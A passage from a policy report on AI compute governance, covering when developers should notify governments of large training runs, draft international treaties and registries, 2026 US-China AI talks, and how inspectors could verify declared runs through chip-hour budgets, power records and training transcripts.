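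| Approving the budget | Question the plan while changes are cheap | Depends on internal records |
| Starting the run | Agree on tests during training and book outside testers | Clear from machine logs |
| Crossing the threshold | Test a partly trained model | Depends on the counting rule |
| Finishing | Test the model before staff rely on it | Unclear if reinforcement learning continues |
| First internal use | Ask the company to limit what the model can reach | Unclear, because staff may try out checkpoints |
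| Release | Warn the public and respond to incidents | Public |

Chip orders come first but reveal little about what the company will train. Belfield argued in January 2025 that a cluster drawing 1 gigawatt makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, because it is too large to be the best way of serving customers. If so, a big enough order is a sign of a large run, though a weaker one as demand from customers grows.

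A company first has a definite plan for a run when it decides the budget. But it can easily dispute when it made that decision, as Iran disputed when it had decided to build its plant at Fordow, so the start of training is a better legal backstop. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have attached a heavier duty to the same point, requiring developers to put safety protocols in place before they started training, according to the California State Assembly.

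*AI Model Registries* recommends registration before public release, when a model becomes available to many more people who might misuse it. It acknowledges that a model can do harm earlier, through theft or a loss of control during testing. It also notes that American regulators require new drugs to be registered before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, suggests that a requirement triggered only by release would come too late.

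Governments can also use different triggers for different information, as Biden's 2023 order did for training runs, computing clusters and safety tests.

### How fast a cluster crosses a threshold

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It passes 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

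Suppose a law required notice only once a run had crossed 10^25 FLOP, and allowed two weeks to send it. For this cluster, the notice would be due on day 17. A run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP takes these chips a week, so officials might not hear of it until ten days after it ended. The largest run that could finish before its notice was due is given by:

Largest run = threshold + cluster speed × two weeks

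| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Largest run finished before the notice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4.9 × 10^26 |

A notice based on the plan avoids most of this problem, because the deadline does not depend on the speed of the chips. The EU's two-week deadline can start running when a company learns that its model will cross the threshold. If the company completes its compute estimate two months before training, officials should hear about the run at least six weeks before it starts.

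The gap reopens if the company completes its estimate the day before training, because it could then finish the week-long run before the two weeks were up. The Act also requires notice "without delay", which should discourage this, but a deadline before the start of training would be clearer.

How early that deadline should be depends on what officials need time for. In the example from Erben and colleagues, preparation takes four weeks. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 chips, a notice sent almost four months into training would still leave four weeks before training ended. On 100,000 chips, the notice would have to arrive around the day training started, and on a million chips, 25 days before the start. Post-training usually adds some time, but a rule shouldn't depend on it. Requiring notice 30 days before training starts would cover all three cases.

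Access shortly before release cannot replace this warning. Trump's June 2026 order provides a window of up to 30 days, so an authority that began its four weeks of preparation on the first day would have at most two days left for testing. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, that window replaced a 90-day review that had been under consideration.

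### One run under each schedule

Suppose a company decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It trains the model on 100,000 chips from 1 May to 4 June, gives it to trusted partners on 1 September and releases it to the public on 1 October.

Two of the schedules in the table come from MIRI (2024) and a draft treaty. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in California. It supported Commerce's quarterly reports but wanted an extra notice whenever a company made an unexpected decision to train above the threshold, and suggested a deadline of about one business week for that notice. The draft treaty, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, would require a report before training starts. The run would be approved automatically if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. The treaty would ban a run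 this large, so the table uses only its timetable.

| Schedule | Period | When officials hear of the run |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's extra notice | About one business week after an unexpected decision | 8 March |
| EU AI Act | Two weeks after the company knows it will cross | 15 March |
| Draft treaty | Before the start, with 30 days for a reply | 1 April |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Quarterly, covering the next six months | 15 April |
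| Notice only after crossing 10^25 | Two weeks | 17 May |
| California's SB 27 | Monthly | June, as part of May's total |
| Trump's 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release to partners, voluntary | 2 August |
| *AI Model Registries* | Before public release, with updates twice a year | By 1 October |

If the company decided on 20 April instead, MIRI's notice would be due on 27 April and the EU's on 4 May, three days into the run. Commerce would not have heard about the run until 15 July, almost six weeks after training ended. Only the draft treaty would force the company to delay the start of the run, until 20 May or later.

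### When the plan changes

A notice can go out of date soon after a company sends it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month. A pause like that would leave officials with the wrong end date and could mean that testers have no model to test when they expect one. A declaration system therefore needs rules for reporting changes to a run as well as for the first notice.

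The European Commission's 30% margin covers how accurate an estimate should be when the company makes it, but not how far a plan may change before the company must amend its notice. *AI Model Registries* would require a full new entry when a version exceeds the most capable earlier one by 20% in size, data or compute. Smaller updates would need little more than a name.

On a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a 20% tolerance allows an extra 2.4 × 10^25, enough to train a separate model well above the European threshold. On 100,000 chips, the extra work takes a week. An amendment should be due when the company decides to extend the run, because the run may be nearly over by the time the total passes the tolerance.

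The tolerance should also apply to the total change from the original figure. If each new figure is compared only with the previous one, a company could double the run through four increases of 19% without exceeding the 20% tolerance.

Some changes matter even if the compute stays the same. Moving the run to another data centre affects who can protect it, and finishing a month early affects the testers. Under the draft treaty, its agency would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and a developer would report any that it made. A notification system could similarly list the changes that a company can save for its next report, without requiring approval. For more important changes, MIRI's deadline of one business week seems about right, though it is too long for a run that lasts three days.

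Companies should report cancelled runs too. The report takes one line and lets officials release the testers they had booked. If a company later restarts the run, it should send a new notice, because the old dates no longer apply.

Runs that unexpectedly cross a threshold are harder to declare in advance. Suppose a company plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, and decides near the end to continue to 1.1 × 10^25. On 100,000 chips, the run would cross the threshold seven hours after its planned end. The Commission expects the company to monitor its total compute, but monitoring would give little advance notice in this case.

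A better rule would require notice when the upper end of the estimate exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With a margin of 30%, the rule would cover any run with a central estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of these runs would stay below the threshold, and their developers would have sent an unnecessary form.

Companies might go further and declare every run they could conceivably carry out, to avoid a fine. This adds little work if a declaration brings no other duties, but it can make the notices unreliable for planning. If a company declares ten runs and completes two, an authority that reserves four weeks of testing for each declared run will have set aside 40 weeks and used eight. A dangerous run is also easier to overlook among many that may never happen.

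Officials could discourage companies from declaring far more than they train by asking how likely each planned run is and comparing the answers with what happened. MIRI suggested that Commerce track how accurately companies predicted their activity over the next six months, so that it could adjust how often they had to report. The same record would show which companies habitually over-declared.

### Whether early notice slows research

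*AI Model Registries* argues that early registration would frustrate developers who are experimenting with new designs or do not plan to release a model. They may take a model through many rounds of development and never release it. A high compute threshold partly addresses this objection, because most experiments fall well below it.

For the large runs that remain, Belfield replies that documenting existing plans should take a small fraction of the run's time and money. This is convincing for a run's cluster, dates and approximate size, which companies settle months ahead, but less so for later stages.

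MIRI favours strict reporting but concedes that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know everything they will do in the next six months. It also concedes that post-training improvements can bring large gains in less time than a big training run takes. A company that already controls 100,000 chips can also switch them to a different task without booking any computing capacity.

A notice 30 days before training should ask for firm dates and a rough total, and allow a range for later stages. A company that has an idea on Monday and wants to start training on Tuesday should be able to do so, as long as it sends the notice at once. Otherwise the lead time becomes a waiting period, and the objection that notification slows research becomes much stronger.

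Under the draft treaty's 30-day approval period, a company that wanted to begin a 29-day run immediately would wait longer for approval than it spent training. The agency could extend the period repeatedly, although a state could appeal against excessive delays. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste roughly $70 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, but the company would probably use the chips for other work and lose less.

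### Single notices or regular reports

A separate notice for each run works well for a company that trains one very large model a year. But a company with 100,000 chips could complete ten runs of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. It would have to file ten notices, and officials would learn more from one list that showed how the runs were related.

Regular reports have gaps between them. MIRI warned that a company might start a risky run just after a report, and recommended making the interval proportional to the typical length of large runs. Suppose a company decides on a run after its latest report and starts it on a random day. The chance that it finishes before the next report is:

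(interval between reports − length of run) ÷ interval between reports

A 29-day run has about a 68% chance of starting and finishing between two reports if reports are quarterly, and a 5% chance if they are monthly. For a week-long run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance is still 77% with monthly reports. Making reports much more frequent would amount to returning to single notices.

*AI Model Registries* objects even to quarterly reports, arguing that they would put constant pressure on developers and add little safety-relevant information. It prefers updates twice a year and considers a year too long. A six-month interval is reasonable for a register of released models, whose entries mostly need corrections, but it would be nearly useless for early warning because a company could complete six 29-day runs one after another between updates.

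SB 27's monthly reports would come often enough but would cover compute that companies had already used. A schedule for early warning also has to cover the months ahead, as Commerce's did. The most workable arrangement is probably a monthly list of training planned for the next three months, including the combined compute of smaller runs. The company would send a separate notice only if it decided on a large unlisted run or made an important change to a listed one.

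The company should also report when it first uses a new model internally, since a run that includes reinforcement learning may have no clear end. To enforce SB 27's proposed delay on using new models for AI research, officials would need to know when a model was ready and when its use began, and a monthly total of compute would not show either date.

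## Draft treaties and an international registry, 2023 to 2026

When a country requires developers to declare training runs, the information goes to one government, or in the EU's case to one group of governments. Since 2023, several writers have proposed a record of training runs that rival countries could share.

In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. A month later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was favourable to the idea of such an agency. Neither OpenAI's leaders nor Guterres explained who would declare a project or who could read the declaration. Later proposals include these details but differ on them.

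### Agencies that oversee national regulators

Belfield's agency would deal mainly with governments. Companies would declare their training runs in their home countries, and the agency would certify countries whose rules met its standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency as one of four linked institutions. Another is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar uncertified countries from importing advanced AI chips.

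An agency like this could ask a regulator for a sample of its files and check whether officials had followed up on late or inconsistent declarations. It would not need a copy of every declaration, so most trade secrets would stay in the home country. But a certificate is evidence only about the regulator's procedures, and a government with good rules for private companies could still exempt a military laboratory from them.

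Scholefield and colleagues (2025) propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers training above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development only if the institutes found the risks unacceptable. Each institute would presumably hold the details of runs in its own country and share its conclusions with the others.

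This could become difficult when the institutes disagreed. If the British institute wanted to stop an American run, it would need to see the American evidence. But *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* advised both institutes not to pass test results to their network before a model's release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines an agency that would receive reports on computing work at fixed intervals. The agency would look more closely if a run exceeded an agreed threshold, a report was missed, an outsider made a credible complaint, or chip activity didn't match the declared work. Because the reports are regular, it would also hear from developers whose runs stayed below the threshold.

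### The MIRI draft and its Article IV

Four researchers at MIRI drafted the most detailed treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could adopt a proposal only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency that would implement the treaty.

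Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is meant for models that existed before the treaty. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a declaration and approval, and smaller runs need neither.

Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

1. France reports the run to the CTB before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
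2. CTB staff examine the code and data at the company's site or through a secure system, which logs their access to the data. If they don't get enough access, the CTB can refuse the run.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must consent in writing, and either can demand changes.
4. During training, the CTB can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.
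5. Afterwards, France must hand over the finished model if the CTB asks for it.

The CTB would share information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each could check it independently. Germany would have no right to this information, although the Executive Council could show sensitive material to countries it invited to its discussions. Under the related draft with automatic approval after 30 days, the agency would not share declarations unless it found a violation.

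The MIRI draft sets no minimum notice period. It also has no automatic approval and no deadline for an answer, so either inspector could block the French run indefinitely by not signing.

Under its counting rules, a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, which other rules might exclude as experiments. Developers also can't lower their compute totals by switching to a less precise number format.

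Article IV does not clearly require developers to add together the compute used in separate runs. On a literal reading, a developer could apply 100 rounds of post-training to one model, each using 9 × 10^21 FLOP, without having to declare any of them. The total would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the limit for a single post-training run.

The draft's rules on chips would make this slow. Article V requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Under the draft's optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the 100 rounds would take nearly 22 months.

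Each country would also have 120 days to give the CTB a register of its larger clusters, listing the chips' location, number, type and serial numbers. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

### Why the thresholds are so low

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example international agreement would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, and the agreement would let people keep using them. The institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a training run at the limit at around a million dollars.

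MIRI proposes such a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers cannot measure them before training.

Progress in training methods is another reason. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and it suspects that the recent rate is higher. If the treaty took a year to come into force, 10^24 FLOP would then be enough to train a model that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. After two years, the equivalent would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

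A fixed limit would allow better models every year unless research also stopped, so the draft would ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such bans are controversial and normally a bad idea.

The lower threshold has a more practical basis. Hobbyists are unlikely to use 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs just above the threshold, the CTB would learn whether small models were becoming more capable despite the research ban.

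Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaks through inspections. They still think it is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Readers who accept that figure and think superintelligence could come soon have good reason to want a low limit. If the danger is remote, or begins only at 10^28 FLOP, the treaty would do considerable harm with little benefit.

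Critics may also fear that governments would use monitoring of researchers and data centres for repression. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is reasonable, but it again depends on superintelligence being close.

Low limits are also harder to enforce, as MIRI admits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks much like a hotel's or a hospital's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

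At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 reach it in 29 days. Those 1,000 chips would need almost 80 years to reach 10^27. Enforcing a ban at 10^24 FLOP therefore depends on finding sites that satellites would probably miss, unlike enforcing one at 10^27.

Among honest developers, the burden would fall mostly on those doing the smallest runs in the range. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, which many university groups could afford. Each such run would need American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, but either country could veto them.

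These thresholds are part of a plan for halting AI development, and a registry would not need them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A shared record of very large runs would be one such measure.

### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Four give compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and do not specify thresholds.

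| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |
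| The four on verification | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. A run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which companies already have to declare in the EU, would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the next two.

Limits on speed can matter more than limits on total compute. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed (about 10,000 recent chips) would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's maximum speed would take about 290 days.

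Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, while only four would have an authority approve runs in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten have no separate category for a registry of runs, but several proposals would audit "declared" runs, which presupposes some record of them. The emphasis on chips makes sense because an inspector can find a chip its owner failed to declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that international proposals also rely on technology that is not yet ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

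### Three designs for a shared registry

If governments wanted only a shared record of training runs, without the power to stop a run, they could send declarations to a central agency, exchange declarations bilaterally, or keep national registries that share short entries.

A central registry would be the easiest to use. The agency running it could apply one threshold and one counting rule everywhere and add up the parts of a run that moved between countries. Small states would get information they cannot collect themselves.

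However, all the agency's members would have to trust the same staff, and one successful intrusion could expose every developer's plans. The agency could reduce the damage by holding only short notices. Even the MIRI draft, which demands much more, forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the training site. The United States and China, the two most important members, would have the least incentive to join, because they would supply most of the entries and would mainly learn about each other, which they could do without an agency.

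An exchange between those two states would work more like the launch notices of 1988. Neither would have to trust an outside body, and each could compare the other's notices with its own intelligence. But an unreported training run would be harder to spot than an unreported launch, because early-warning systems can't detect training runs.

The notices exchanged would have few readers, but one would be the main rival, so they would have to be very short. Each country would report because the other did, and that reciprocity can break down, as it did between Russia and the United States under the Hague Code. A country with many large runs might similarly resent a rival that declared only a few. Other countries would remain outside the exchange. Scher and colleagues think that if a halt covered only the United States and China, the next country could catch up with them in perhaps a couple of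 years. That would be a serious flaw in a ban, but a record of the largest runs would still be useful without those other countries.

Linked national registries fit existing law best. Developers would send full declarations to their own country's authority, which would pass on perhaps the quarter in which the run is expected, the approximate compute and the company's name. An intrusion into one registry would expose the full details of only that country's runs. The registries would need a common threshold, because the European threshold is a tenth of the one in American state laws.

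Each government would have to trust the others to report honestly on their own companies, and any of them could leave out a secret state project. Certification by an agency like Belfield's would help more with careless regulators than with dishonest ones.

Access to chips, Belfield's incentive for joining, should appeal to countries that import them. It would give the United States little reason to join, since US companies design the leading chips, and it might not be enough for China either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both countries also lack a national registry of training runs to link.

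A small exchange between the United States and China seems the most realistic start, since it needs only two signatures and no new agency. Both governments would have to collect declarations from their own companies to take part, and these records could later be linked with Europe's. A central agency would be worth creating mainly if governments also wanted international inspections.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

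No government appears to have publicly backed an international registry of training runs. The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, does not provide for a registry. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), countries that sign the convention take on no duties specific to general-purpose models.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research, and the dialogue lets governments exchange views and practices on non-military AI. Neither has a mandate to collect declarations.

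Talks between the United States and China have gone somewhat further. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

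Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models. These subjects are more closely related to training than an incident channel is, but China's public summary did not list them.

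EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would report, or what either government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

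The two governments could use the same channel for notices of planned runs, as the United States and Russia do for launch notices through their risk reduction centres. Neither appears to have suggested this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, thought cooperation might begin with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A notice giving only a run's date and approximate size might qualify.

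Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump's objection might still allow a voluntary exchange of notices, but it would rule out an agency with powers like the CTB's.

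Bessent reported one agreement from Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither country would learn from this what the other was training. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The United States would have to relax such restrictions before it could offer China chips as a reward for joining a registry.

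The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

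## Checking a declaration against other evidence

If governments exchanged notices of training runs, each would want to know whether the other's were true. Regulators have the same problem with domestic companies. They need to find out whether a developer described its declared run truthfully and whether it used its machines for anything else. A developer could report every detail of one run correctly while training a larger model on other chips in the same building.

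*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides these two questions into four checks, adapted from a framework the IAEA uses.

| Check | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work happened as described |
| 1.B | The declared work complies with the rules |
| 2.A | The declared machines did no other large-scale work |
| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters |

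Check 1.B matters less for a duty to notify, which does not forbid any run. The other three all matter, because a developer with something to hide will try to get past the weakest one. A developer could also hide part of a run from one check and part from another, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold at half the overall threshold.

Here, a workload declaration is a statement of how a particular model or output was computed. It would include the model's parameters, training data, code and intermediate results, far more than the EU's short notice contains. The developer would submit it through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

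### A budget of chip time

Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 50,000 chips over 60 days. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% utilisation, the cluster could have performed:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.184 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The declared run accounts for only 48% of that total. The remaining compute, about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would be enough to train another model of the same size.

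There may be an innocent explanation, which an inspector can test by drawing up a budget in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The cluster had 72 million chip-hours available, and the declared run needed 34.7 million at 40% utilisation.

Power records show when the chips were busy. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100 chips, so this cluster would draw roughly 50 megawatts at full load. Suppose the meters show full load for 45 days and almost nothing for the other 15. Bills from the cloud company that owns the site show that another customer rented 10,000 of the chips throughout those 45 days. The developer's own logs show 6 million chip-hours spent answering customers' questions.

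| Use | Evidence | Chip-hours (millions) | Possible training at 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | Declaration | 34.7 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Idle | Power records | 18.0 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Another customer | Cloud bills | 10.8 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Serving the developer's customers | Developer's logs | 6.0 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | None | 2.5 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 72.0 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

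The unexplained part is now too small to have trained a separate model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Some of this evidence is more reliable than the rest. An inspector can install and seal a power meter, but the developer produces the logs itself, and the other customer might be a front for the developer. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a random sample of customers' prompts to check that the model produced the logged answers.

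### Errors in utilisation

Without the other records, the developer could explain the whole gap by claiming that its run was inefficient, because at 19% utilisation the declared run would have kept all 50,000 chips busy for 60 days. With the records, subtracting idle time, the other customer's use and the logged work leaves only 37.2 million chip-hours, so the run must have achieved at least 37% utilisation.

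However, the records do not set an upper limit on utilization. If the run achieved 50%, it needed only 27.8 million chip-hours. Including the unexplained time, the developer would then have had 9.4 million chip-hours left, enough for a secret run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of ten percentage points could therefore hide a model that the developer would have to declare in Europe.

The same budget is much more useful for checking the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the chip-hours left after subtracting idle time and the other customer's use could produce only 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the meters and bills are accurate, the inspector can be fairly confident that nobody trained a model above the threshold on these chips alone.

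An inspector could guard against the error by assuming that every developer achieves the best utilisation possible in practice. But if the inspector assumed 50%, an honest developer that achieved 40% would appear to be hiding 6.9 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. This might work for a domestic regulator, but the United States and China seem unlikely to help each other train models more efficiently.

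Inspectors can't reliably calculate the number of operations from power use, because the energy needed per operation varies with the number format, the amount of data moving through memory and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

Chips repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a developer that leaves out this repetition and declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who doesn't account for the repetition will suspect a hidden run. But if the inspector accepts the gap, a developer could store its results instead and use the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP for undeclared work.

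A developer with a secret run also has a reason to exaggerate its harmless work. It could claim to have run the same job several times, or submit code containing calculations it never carried out. Rules designed only to catch under-reported compute would miss this.

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical check that doesn't require an estimate of utilisation. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still generate text answers, but it could not efficiently exchange the large updates needed to train a big model with other groups. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with site visits and cameras, without reading any code. However, the arrangement might prevent the chips from serving images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the check ineffective.

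### Records available under existing law

The EU AI Act already gives regulators some of the information they need to check a declaration. Providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and supply this information on request. The AI Office could use the energy figure to estimate the training compute itself and compare the result with the provider's figure.

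Erben and colleagues consider this comparison highly feasible but concede that it cannot reliably detect fraud, because all the figures come from the provider. For direct verification, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

Cloud companies are a more independent source, and they already collect much of the necessary data for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues think the main obstacle is legal, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. These records would be less useful if the developer and the cloud company belonged to the same corporate group. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the full run.

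Biden's executive order, since revoked, brought the United States closer to compulsory cross-checks by calling for reports on large computing clusters and foreign cloud customers. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits may provide some outside evidence.

Employees may know about false declarations and secret runs. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

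### Checking a training transcript

A budget can show that a declared run was possible, but not that it happened. Researchers have developed the training transcript to show that a run happened. It is a record of the data, code and saved intermediate models, which an inspector can use to recompute parts of the run.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using transcripts to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally log snapshots of the model's parameters, and inspectors would check that the developer's transcript led to the same values. Shavit built on "proof of learning", a method published by Hengrui Jia and colleagues in 2021. Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud added tests for forged transcripts, under the name "proof of training data".

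The basic check has four steps:

1. **Commit.** During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. It sends the inspector a hash of these files, a short string that changes if anyone alters them but does not reveal their contents.
2. **Draw.** Once the developer has committed to the whole run, the inspector picks segments at random.
3. **Recompute.** The developer supplies the checkpoints and data for those segments. The inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the training steps on trusted machines.
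4. **Compare.** The inspector measures how far each result is from the checkpoint that the developer saved at the end of the segment.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a similar commitment for arms-control declarations themselves. A state would commit to a complete list of sensitive sites at the outset, then reveal entries one at a time as inspections and diplomacy progressed. States could commit to a list of training runs in the same way. The commitment would stop a state from changing the list later, but not from leaving a run off it.

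Random sampling makes the check affordable. If a developer invented a share *s* of the segments and the inspector tests *k* of them, the chance of missing the fraud is at most:

(1 − s)^k

The inspector needs to check 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a developer that invented 10% of its run, and 299 segments if the developer invented only 1%. Recomputing 1% of the declared 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 recent chips about two weeks at 40% utilisation.

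The segments must also form one continuous run. Otherwise the developer could join records from different models, and a random sample would probably miss the few places where the records were joined. The inspector can use hashes to check that each segment ends where the next begins, and that the last one ends with the model the developer uses.

It is just as important to check where the training run started. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, continues for another 1 × 10^25 FLOP and declares only the second part. Every declared segment would pass inspection, but the first 4 × 10^25 FLOP would stay hidden. Scher and Thiergart would prevent this by requiring the run to start from random parameters that the inspector can reproduce.

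A dishonest developer can also tamper with the training code, for example by having it copy in parameters calculated elsewhere instead of learning them. Putting the data in a random order defeats many forgeries, because the developer can no longer design a sequence that leads to a chosen result. But this defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. Inspectors would need other tests for this stage, which accounts for a growing share of training.

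### Recomputation tests in 2025 and 2026

An honestly reported segment may not reproduce exactly, because different chips can give slightly different results, and even the same chip may do so when it repeats a calculation. The inspector therefore has to allow some error, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide within that allowance.

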